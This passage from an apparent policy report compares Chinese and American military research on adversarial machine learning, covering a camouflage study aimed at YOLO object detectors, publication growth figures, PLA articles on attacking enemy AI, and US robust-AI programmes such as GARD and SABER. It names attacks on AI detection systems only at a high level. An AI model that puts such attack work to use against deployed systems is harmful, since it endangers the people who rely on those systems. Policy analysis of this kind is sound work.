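| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, 2026 | Fraunhofer IOSB | Camouflage friendly forces, test detectors | YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 |

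The two groups cannot be told apart by the models they attack or the types of institution they work in. Stated aims vary within each group. The launch-vehicle academy is as open about its military purpose as the Norwegian and Dutch teams, while the PLA Army team is less open.

Chinese organisations contributed to about one and a half times as many articles on adversarial machine learning as American organisations did. Their yearly output grew by 105 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while American output fell by 9 per cent. This gives the PLA a larger pool of knowledge and people to draw on. But India's output grew by 395 per cent over the same period, so rapid growth does not indicate a plan to exploit US systems.

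The PLA's official newspaper has also repeatedly published articles about attacking enemy AI over several years. The American proposals are more scattered, and Conti's includes a notice that it does not represent the US Army. This makes the Chinese idea look closer to an official position. The contrast is only partial, because Kramer spoke publicly as a Pentagon official and the PLA's articles also appeared under individual names.

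The United States and China differ most clearly in their visible spending on protecting their own AI. The United States has named programmes for robust AI, such as GARD and SABER, with public goals and managers. Chinese military researchers do publish defences, such as the hardened radar model from Shanghai, but CSET's studies of PLA purchasing report no counterpart to the US programmes. Someone who supports the claim could argue from this that the PLA writes about attacking AI but does not buy protection for its own. However, a Chinese programme could be secret, or it could be run through universities and research funds and so not show up as an equipment contract.
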